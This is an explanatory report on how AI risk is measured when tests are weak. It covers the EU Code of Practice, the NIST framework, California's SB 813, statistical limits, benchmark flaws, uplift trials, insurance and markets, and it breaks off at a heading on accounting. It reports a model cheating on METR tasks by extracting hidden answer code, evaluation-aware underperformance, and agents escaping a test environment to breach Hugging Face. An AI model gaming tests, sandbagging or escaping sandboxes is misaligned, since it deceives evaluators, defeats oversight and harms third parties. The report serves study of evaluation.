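# Measuring AI risk where no reliable test exists

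## What AI risk standards ask to be measured

AI risk measurement means estimating how likely an AI system is to contribute to harm, and how bad that harm would be. Developers do it before they release a new model, and auditors and public bodies do some of it too. Since 2023, governments and standards agencies have written texts on what the estimates should cover and what should follow from them. The work is hard because several of the most serious risks have no test that others can trust. The harms have also been rare or have never happened, so there is no record of losses to count. The estimates then have to come from a model of how the harm would come about, or from expert judgement.

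The European Union's AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which turns part of the Act into working practice, applies the same definition to doubtful cases in its list of risks. Both parts matter because very different risks can have the same average harm. A 1-in-100 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but a regulator may reasonably want to treat them differently.

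An *evaluation* is a test, run under set conditions, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It may be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network for the model to break into, or a "human uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A reliable test gives stable results when repeated and measures what the standard is about. Samwald and colleagues divide reliability into reproducibility, internal validity (the result is accurate within the test setting) and external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside that setting). External validity is the hardest to establish for AI risk, because the behaviour that matters happens outside the laboratory and often depends on people the evaluator has never met.

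An *outcome-based standard* sets a result that the developer must reach and lets the developer choose the method. For example, it might require the yearly chance of model theft to stay below one in a thousand, without requiring the company to keep its model on an isolated network. That figure is a *risk threshold*, a level of risk at which the developer must stop, add protection or ask permission.

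### Capability, safeguards and harm

In AI risk standards, "measuring risk" may refer to any of three quantities. Two are properties of the product, and the third is an outcome. If the concern is that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator can measure the model's capability, for example by removing its protections and scoring its answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions. The evaluator can also measure how well a safeguard works, for example by counting the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks when skilled testers try to get past it. The third quantity is the risk of harm itself, which someone can estimate as the probability that a person uses the model to cause an outbreak within a year and the number of casualties that would follow.

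The same test scores can be compatible with very different levels of risk. In an invented example, 200 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, the safeguards would stop 95 per cent of them, and one in a thousand of the rest would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.01 a year, about one a century. A safeguard test might provide the 95 per cent figure, and a capability test might loosely inform the one in a thousand, but no test of the model provides the number of people who would try. If that number is 20 instead of 200, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.001 a year, and if it is 2,000, it rises to 0.1, a hundredfold difference.

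Capability scores are still informative about harm, but mostly when they are low. If a model cannot help with any step of making a weapon, it adds little to the risk, whoever uses it and however weak its safeguards are. So a low score supports a claim of low risk almost by itself, provided the test brought out the model's full ability. A high score removes that argument but doesn't show whether the risk is slight or grave, which depends on the safeguards, the attackers and the rest of the world. A standard that relies on capability measures therefore works best while models are weak and helps developers of the strongest models least.

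### Outcomes set as metrics or as principles

The fullest proposal for regulating AI by outcomes is the "regulatory market". In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that existing approaches suffer from a technical deficit, because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. They argue that handing the job to industry standards bodies creates a democratic deficit, because private companies then decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme would regulate.

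Under their proposal, a government decides on the outcomes it wants, and private firms that want to act as regulators must show that their methods achieve those outcomes to get a licence. The government then requires AI companies, or companies that use AI, to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete for customers and have an incentive to develop better methods of supervision, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. The government also audits the regulators. In the earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a regulator must continue to demonstrate results to keep its licence.

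Outcomes in this scheme can be metrics or principles. Hadfield and Clark's metrics measure how often a system approves fraudulent transactions or how often illegal content appears online. Their principles are looser. One is a "reasonably low incidence" of accidents in self-driving vehicles, and another is a ban on hiring practices that have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups.

An outcome-based rule worded as a principle still needs facts to check it against. The two principles in the examples leave open how low is low enough, or which disparities are justified, but fraudulent payments, illegal posts, car accidents and rejected job applicants all occur in large numbers, and an auditor can count them afterward. A catastrophe that has never occurred provides no such facts. A legislature could avoid choosing a number by requiring that the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic be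 "reasonably low" and leaving the calculation to the regulators. The licensing authority would still have to decide whether an applicant's methods achieve the result, and without some way of checking, it could not tell a careful regulator from a lax one.

Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every circumstance. The difficulty also extends beyond their proposal, since any rule that sets a limit on harm requires someone to judge whether a given model exceeds it. Three recent texts give quite different instructions for when nobody can judge this with confidence.

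### Writing the gap down

The least demanding instruction is to document the risks that go unmeasured. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations list their risks under "map" and choose ways to measure them under "measure", where the first item, MEASURE 1.1, calls for starting with the most significant risks. Under the same item, risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented", according to NIST's *Measure* page in the framework's online playbook.

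That sentence covers two situations. An organisation may be unable to measure a risk because no method exists, or it may have decided that the measurement costs too much. The playbook helps to separate them by suggesting that organisations document the risks that will go unmeasured, "including justification for non-measurement". This request for reasons appears in the playbook's optional guidance, not in the framework's own text. The playbook also suggests that organisations record the metrics they considered but did not use. An outside reader can then see whether the organisation passed over a measure that would have made its product look worse.

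Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations should consider ways to track risks that current techniques cannot readily assess or that have no metric yet. Tracking is less demanding than measuring, since a company can log incidents and complaints for years without estimating the probability of the harm it fears. The log may eventually become a loss record if the risk produces many small warning events, but if the first clear sign would be the disaster itself, the log may stay empty until then.

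The playbook urges organisations to develop new metrics where existing ones are inadequate, check whether measurements from one context hold in others, and bring in assessors from outside the development team. It also suggests acceptable limits, but only for the system's performance, such as the distribution of its errors. Nothing in MEASURE 1.1 links an unmeasured risk to a decision. A company that writes "we could not measure this", gives its reasons and releases the product has done what that item recommends. The text gives no guidance on what a developer should do about a large risk that cannot be measured, which is understandable because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every sector and size.

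The wording may change, as NIST's site still described a revised version as in progress in August 2026. The site links the revision to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice mentions no change to the measurement provisions. NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to design evaluations that fit their own purposes, and took public comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

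### Measurable tiers for risks that resist measurement

The EU's Code of Practice goes much further. Its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and could spread at scale. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The obligations behind the Code are law even for companies that don't sign, and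 the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory first identifies its risks and then analyses each one. It runs evaluations under Measure 3.2 and builds a risk model under Measure 3.3, meaning a description of the ways a risk could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 then calls for an estimate of "the probability and severity of harm". This estimate is a full outcome measure, and NIST's MEASURE 1.1 has no equivalent.

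The estimate, however, can take almost any form. It "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Samwald and colleagues give examples that run from a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros, through a matrix entry such as "unlikely" probability with "high" impact, down to a single score such as "moderate", so one word can satisfy the format. The main constraint should come from the requirement that signatories use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, a level beyond best practice. Because this standard is relative, a signatory can faithfully apply the best available method for a risk and still produce a poor estimate if that method is poor.

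Measure 4.1 sets the limit against which a company judges its model, and here the language tightens. For each risk the signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", levels that mark how dangerous a model has become. The tiers have to refer to model capabilities, at least one of them must lie above the model's present level, and they must be "measurable". The Code has a long glossary with no entry for that word. There is an exception: where tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria. But the exception is closed to four "specified systemic risks", which Appendix 1.4 lists and every signatory must assess:

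- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code allows a company to say that it cannot define measurable tiers for a lesser risk, but not for the four risks the Code treats as most important.

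Samwald and colleagues do not rank the four risks by the quality of their tests, but going by the descriptions, cyber offence looks easiest to test, at least for capability, because an evaluator can build a practice network and observe whether the model breaks in. Nobody can run the final steps for biological and other weapons, so evaluators use uplift studies, question sets and stand-ins for classified material. Manipulation experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts one person's opinion, but the listed risk concerns whole populations and people who cannot detect the influence on them.

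Loss of control probably has the weakest tests. The risk depends heavily on what a model tends to do when no one is checking, and the Code counts deception as a possible source of it. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". If that can happen, a reassuring result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Rerunning the test would not show which, because both would give the same stable result. The test can therefore pass every reproducibility check and still fail to measure the risk.

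A company can define measurable tiers for loss of control because only the tiers have to be measurable. Tiers must refer to capabilities but need not include propensities or estimates of harm, so a signatory can base them on something testable, such as a model's ability to complete long tasks without supervision. This places the limit on capability, while the Act is concerned with harm, so the signatory has to connect the two by argument. Measure 4.1 requires a justification of how the tiers ensure that each risk is acceptable. For loss of control, even the capability measure is open to doubt, because a model that under-performs in tests will appear to belong in a lower tier than it does.

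The Code also lets developers compare models instead of measuring a new model's risk in absolute terms. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves work when a product line changes slowly. But the older model may have been considered acceptable on little more than the absence of known problems, and the new model is then accepted on the same basis, without anyone having estimated a probability of harm.

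The Code has no separate procedure for a signatory that completes these steps and still does not know how large the risk is. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The closest the Code comes to a rule for missing evidence is a recital in its preamble, which recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The recital applies this principle only to identifying risks, saying that companies should take account of where adoption and research are heading. It does not say that they should treat an unmeasured risk as unacceptable.

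### Leaving the metrics to the verifier

California took a third course when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 (Chapter 179, Statutes of 2026) on 9 September 2026. The law creates "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. This resembles a regulatory market in that a government vouches for private assessors. Unlike in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, however, the state sets no outcome for the assessors to achieve, and no company has to hire one. Under Section 8898.4 of the Government Code, the law may not be read as requiring anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit (chaptered text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also calls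 the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

The statute leaves it to the IVO to propose how risks are measured. It defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for that assessment". An applicant must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, and the agency considers them along with the applicant's staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The law does not name particular risks, set a threshold, prescribe a form for estimates or include a rule for risks that have no metric. An IVO that encounters such a risk could report that it has no metric, substitute a capability score or leave the risk out, and the text does not favour any of these options.

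Designation depends on skill in assessing risk, but the law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can examine these safeguards and procedures thoroughly, and confirm that every one is in place, without judging how likely the model is to cause harm.

Earlier drafts of the law required more. In the first version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a private body seeking designation had to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. The plan had to address cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. Certification would have given a developer a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or damage. That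 version came close to an outcome standard because it stated the limit as a principle and offered a legal benefit for meeting it. A later draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, dropped certification but still allowed an audit to take the form of an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition drops that option as well. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law now counts only as relevant evidence in court and does not settle the case.

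A provision in the early drafts, since deleted, required the private bodies to report every year on the adequacy of existing evaluation resources and mitigation measures. The legislature would have learned from these reports where verifiers lacked the means to measure a risk. Under the enacted law, the annual report covers summaries of the IVO's standards and methodologies, and changes to its governance, funding and application details. A verifier can therefore describe all the methods it used without mentioning the risks it had no method to measure.

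The agency could still fix this by asking applicants what they do when no metric exists, though the statute does not require it to. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

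## Why tests and market prices can be missing

A verifier can lack a metric for several unrelated reasons. In some cases a bigger test would provide the metric, in others only a different test would, and for some harms no test of the model alone could. In other fields, people who cannot test a risk directly often look at insurance premiums or accident counts. These are weak sources for catastrophic AI harm, partly because the technology is young and partly because of how insurance and markets pay out.

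### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a developer wants to show that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests. It runs n trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, and the developer needs to know how high it could be.

If the trials are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

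(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below about 3 per cent. A claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one trial fails.

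Software can easily run 300,000 trials, but the bound on the failure rate also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. If the developer made the 300,000 requests by rewording 1,000 originals, and the safeguard treats every rewording alike, it has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. Sampling from ordinary traffic is no better, because if one request in a million is dangerous, a sample of 300,000 will probably contain none. Attackers also don't pick requests at random. Once one finds a wording that works, others can reuse it, so the average failure rate in an earlier sample no longer predicts how often they will succeed.

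Some harms can only be counted by the year, and no realistic record is long enough to show that their rate is very low. The limit used as an example earlier was a yearly chance of model theft below one in a thousand. A company with ten years free of theft can claim only that the yearly chance is below about 26 per cent (by the exact formula, since the rule of three is rough for so few years). Reaching one in a thousand would take about 3,000 company-years without a theft, or two centuries of clean records from 15 companies, whose security would have changed many times by then. A clean record is still useful for ruling out high rates, but most proposed limits for catastrophic risk are far below anything it could confirm.

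### Tests that run out of range

More trials do not help when the tasks are too short or too easy for the model. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it ran its suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the model's cheating (METR, 2026).

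| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none published |

Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

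Each way of scoring has a problem. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, which may be wrong, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. As a result, the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest of the three figures is also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

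This matters for standards that use capability tiers, as the EU's Code of Practice does. If a company had set a tier at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. The tier would be "measurable" in that anyone could compute the score, but the result would depend on how cheating was counted.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is an expert judgement based partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

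### Scores that reflect something else

A repeatable test can still lack *construct validity*, the match between a test and the quality it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows that construct validity can be hard to achieve even where success looks easy to define. It contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model writes a code change, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts reviewed each problem.

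OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The most common flaw was a hidden test that required one particular implementation. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

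Those flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. The problems come from public code, which AI developers use as training data. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

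The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent. If a model could not solve any of these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room to show real improvement, and a rise might only mean that a model had memorised more answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to retract the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents with a human check found 200 broken tasks, while engineers working separately found 249. Some tasks, for example, had hidden tests that were too weak and passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If the other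 70 per cent were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3 must have come from broken tasks.

These tests cover programming, where a computer can run the answer. OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions because a model that can do long software projects alone may also be able to speed up AI research or act outside human control. At each step in that reasoning, the score could fail to reflect the risk, and an audit of the benchmark doesn't check those steps.

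The problem extends beyond programming. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. It scores each benchmark on how well its design guards against them. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. The paper rates the severity of this failure at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricting access to the benchmark lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which lowers the risk (severity times likelihood) from 0.8 to 0.24. All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of the five dimensions scored.

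The severity and likelihood figures are expert guesses. When five of the paper's authors separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The list is useful as a set of questions to ask about a test, but the scores can't make an invalid test valid.

### Experiments that arrive late and imprecise

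The most direct way to find out whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work is to have them attempt relevant tasks in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance.

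Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A regulator could not tell from this result whether the models doubled a novice's chances.

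The interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many in total as this one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. Each participant would need weeks of supervised time in an equipped laboratory.

A larger trial would also take longer, and this one was already out of date when the researchers published it in February 2026. It tested the leading models of mid-2025, and developers had since released newer ones. The trial is good evidence that the older models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it gives no direct evidence about the models a regulator would have to judge today. The longer a careful experiment takes, the more the regulator has to rely on an argument that the new models resemble the old ones.

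### Harm that depends on people outside the model

Even a perfect test of a model would not measure what people do when they use it, attack with it or defend against it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, with the same 94 per cent accuracy. One hospital introduced it through a randomised rollout and records each time a clinician overrules it. The other let doctors use it as they pleased and kept only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model.

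The same model can cause more harm at one hospital than at another. Suppose it makes 600 errors among 10,000 patients at each of two hospitals. If doctors catch nine errors in ten at the first and half at the second, 60 wrong diagnoses get through at the first and 300 at the second. No benchmark of the model could reveal this difference, because it comes from the hospitals' staffing, training and habits. A study inside each hospital could, and such studies are often the right choice for a product used in a known setting.

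Evaluators may have no setting in which to study a catastrophic risk in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. The damage therefore depended partly on how well the company responded. To estimate the damage beforehand, an evaluator would have had to guess who the victim would be as well as what the agents could do.

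### Counting incidents

When tests fail, the obvious substitute is a record of past AI incidents, and several organisations collect reports of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which describes a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial.

These counts don't adjust for how much people use AI. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the number of incidents per use fell even though the total rose by 150 per cent. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found annual growth of 29.7 to 62.2 per cent across four databases of incidents and lawsuits. He cautions that the figures also reflect changes in reporting, adoption and database coverage, and warns against reading them as estimates of insured losses (*Why AI Risks Are Harder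 to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Homeland Security News Wire).

Money lost is a better measure than a count of reports, but losses caused by AI are hard to identify. An insurer may record a faulty AI system under product liability, or an AI-assisted break-in under cyber crime. IT-Online reports that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data, while businesses surveyed by Allianz ranked it second among their concerns for 2026. Allianz attributes much of the gap to hidden and delayed losses. That may be right, but Allianz sells insurance and benefits when customers believe it.

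Better records of ordinary losses would not show how often disasters happen. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes strike from the many small ones, because the two have a fairly stable statistical relation. Invented legal citations and copyright suits probably have no such relation to an AI-assisted pandemic, which would come about differently.

### What an insurance premium contains

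An insurance premium seems a more promising signal of risk, since the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. For a familiar risk, the premium covers the expected payout, the insurer's costs and profit, and a margin for uncertainty. Subtracting the costs, profit and margin from the premium gives the expected payout. If an insurer charges $500,000 a year for $50 million of cover, and half of the premium covers costs, profit and margin, the expected payout is $250,000 a year, equivalent to a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a full claim.

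The calculation is much less informative for AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026. With few claims, the margin for uncertainty may be most of the premium, and an outsider cannot separate it from the expected loss. Insurers often set the terms of AI policies by simulating how often the model makes errors, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times). A premium set this way depends on the same kind of test that the regulator was hoping to do without. It still adds something, because the insurer has its own money at stake and a reason to check the developer's claims, but it cannot supply information that the tests failed to produce.

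More seriously, the payout limit keeps premiums from reflecting how likely catastrophic losses are. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. An insurer with that limit pays the same for a loss of $50 million as for one of $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to work out how likely the larger loss is.

Nobody sells the much larger policies that might solve this. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement for a public share offering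 that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophic incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A company has a motive to disclose such risks freely, since a warning protects it against later lawsuits, but the insurers' own small limits support Anthropic's warning.

Insurers keep the limits low partly because AI losses may arrive together. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can pay for a few from other homeowners' premiums. If thousands of firms rely on one model, a single fault could hit all of them at once. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports a scenario from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges AI cover, in which a severe event causes about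 $100 billion in direct losses. The figure is not a forecast, and AIUC benefits from demand for cover, but its comparison with terrorism insurance is still useful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the cost, so buyers had trouble finding a price when people most wanted to know the risk.

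### Exclusions and silent cover

Insurers have also begun excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover, while the narrower ones remove only some of these harms or apply only to product liability. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

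Insurers' AI exclusions are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. An insurer must file an exclusion form with a state regulator before using it, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited. AIG, one of the insurers with the option to exclude AI, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. In cyber insurance, Stewarts found in December 2026 that exclusions broad enough to affect a victim like Hugging Face were not yet widespread. An insurer that does exclude AI may consider the risk high or may be unable to estimate it. If an insurer refuses to quote, a regulator has no price to use and can't tell which reason applied.

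Most AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. The broker Aon puts the silent share above 90 per cent, Hindustan Times reports. A business with such a policy pays one premium for all its liabilities, so nobody can separate out the price of the AI risk.

Separate AI insurance policies should produce clearer prices over time. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy, due from the insurer Cowbell in January 2027, that covers small and medium-sized American firms when their AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe answers. Claims on such policies may eventually give insurers a loss record for everyday errors. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures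 to help the American market develop. But some existing AI policies cover only a named model in its declared use, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Eling's study predicts that extreme events and failures that hit many organisations at once will remain much harder to insure than ordinary errors. The risks that already have the best tests will probably be the first to get useful prices.

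### Share prices and prediction markets

Share prices are another outside measure of risk, because a company's owners lose money when it causes a disaster, but they can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, its owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, while the expected harm to everyone is $50 billion. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would also be hard to distinguish from the effect of changes in expected sales.

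For the most extreme risk, even that small effect disappears. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger of AI, and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). An investor who agreed with that estimate would gain nothing by selling Anthropic's shares and buying a supermarket's, since extinction would make both worthless. Strong demand for an AI company's shares therefore doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely.

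A prediction market can't show how likely traders think human extinction is, because nobody could spend the winnings. These markets let people trade directly on whether an event will happen. A "yes" contract pays $1 if it does and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If traders think the chance is 20 per cent, "yes" should cost about 20 cents, but only if the winner can collect and use the money. A "yes" contract on extinction would therefore be worth almost nothing, and its price would sit near zero whether traders thought the chance was 10 per cent or zero.

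Winners could still collect after a lesser catastrophe, but the market price can be wrong when the probability is small. Suppose the true chance of an AI-assisted attack with 10,000 deaths within a year is 0.1 per cent, and "yes" trades at 3 cents. A trader who knows the true figure can buy "no" for 97 cents and will almost certainly receive $1 a year later, a return of about 3 per cent. If a savings account pays 4 per cent and the market pays no interest on the stake, the trader has no reason to correct the price. The market could then show 3 per cent for a risk thirty times smaller, so it could not be used to check whether the risk was below a limit of one in a thousand.

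Markets should do better on events that are more likely and come sooner, such as whether a given company will report a serious security breach this year, because traders can profit from correcting those prices and the outcome is public. A regulator could use such a price as one input, but estimating the chance of mass casualties would still require a model of how a breach could lead to them.

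## How accountants value what has no market

Accountants often have to value things that nobody is trading, such as a bank's unusual loan or a company's stake in a private business, because shareholders expect to see a figure in the accounts. The managers who supply that figure often benefit if it is high. Accounting standards deal with this by ranking the evidence behind each value and requiring the most disclosure where the evidence is weakest. Researchers have studied how investors treat the values with the weakest evidence, so these rules have a track record that AI standards don't yet have.

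The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) issued the American rule as Statement 157 in September 2006, and it is now Topic 820 of the board's codification, or ASC 820. The International Accounting Standards Board issued its own rule, IFRS 13, in May 2011. The two rules share a definition of fair value and most of their measurement guidance, according to KPMG's *Fair value measurement* (2023), although they became less alike when the FASB changed its disclosure requirements in 2018.

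### The price in an imagined sale

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines *fair value* as the price a company would receive for an asset, or pay to transfer a liability, in an orderly transaction between market participants on the measurement date. Accountants call this an exit price. It can differ from what the company paid, and it doesn't depend on what the company intends to do. A bank that plans to hold a loan until the borrower repays it must still estimate what a buyer would pay for it today. A company that buys a patent only to keep rivals from using it must value it as if a buyer would put it to its best use.

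If no market exists, the company has to imagine a sale and estimate the price. It must estimate that same price however poor the evidence is, so readers can compare values across companies and add them up. AI standards are looser about what to estimate. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, allows risk estimates in such different forms that they can't be added together.

### Three levels of evidence

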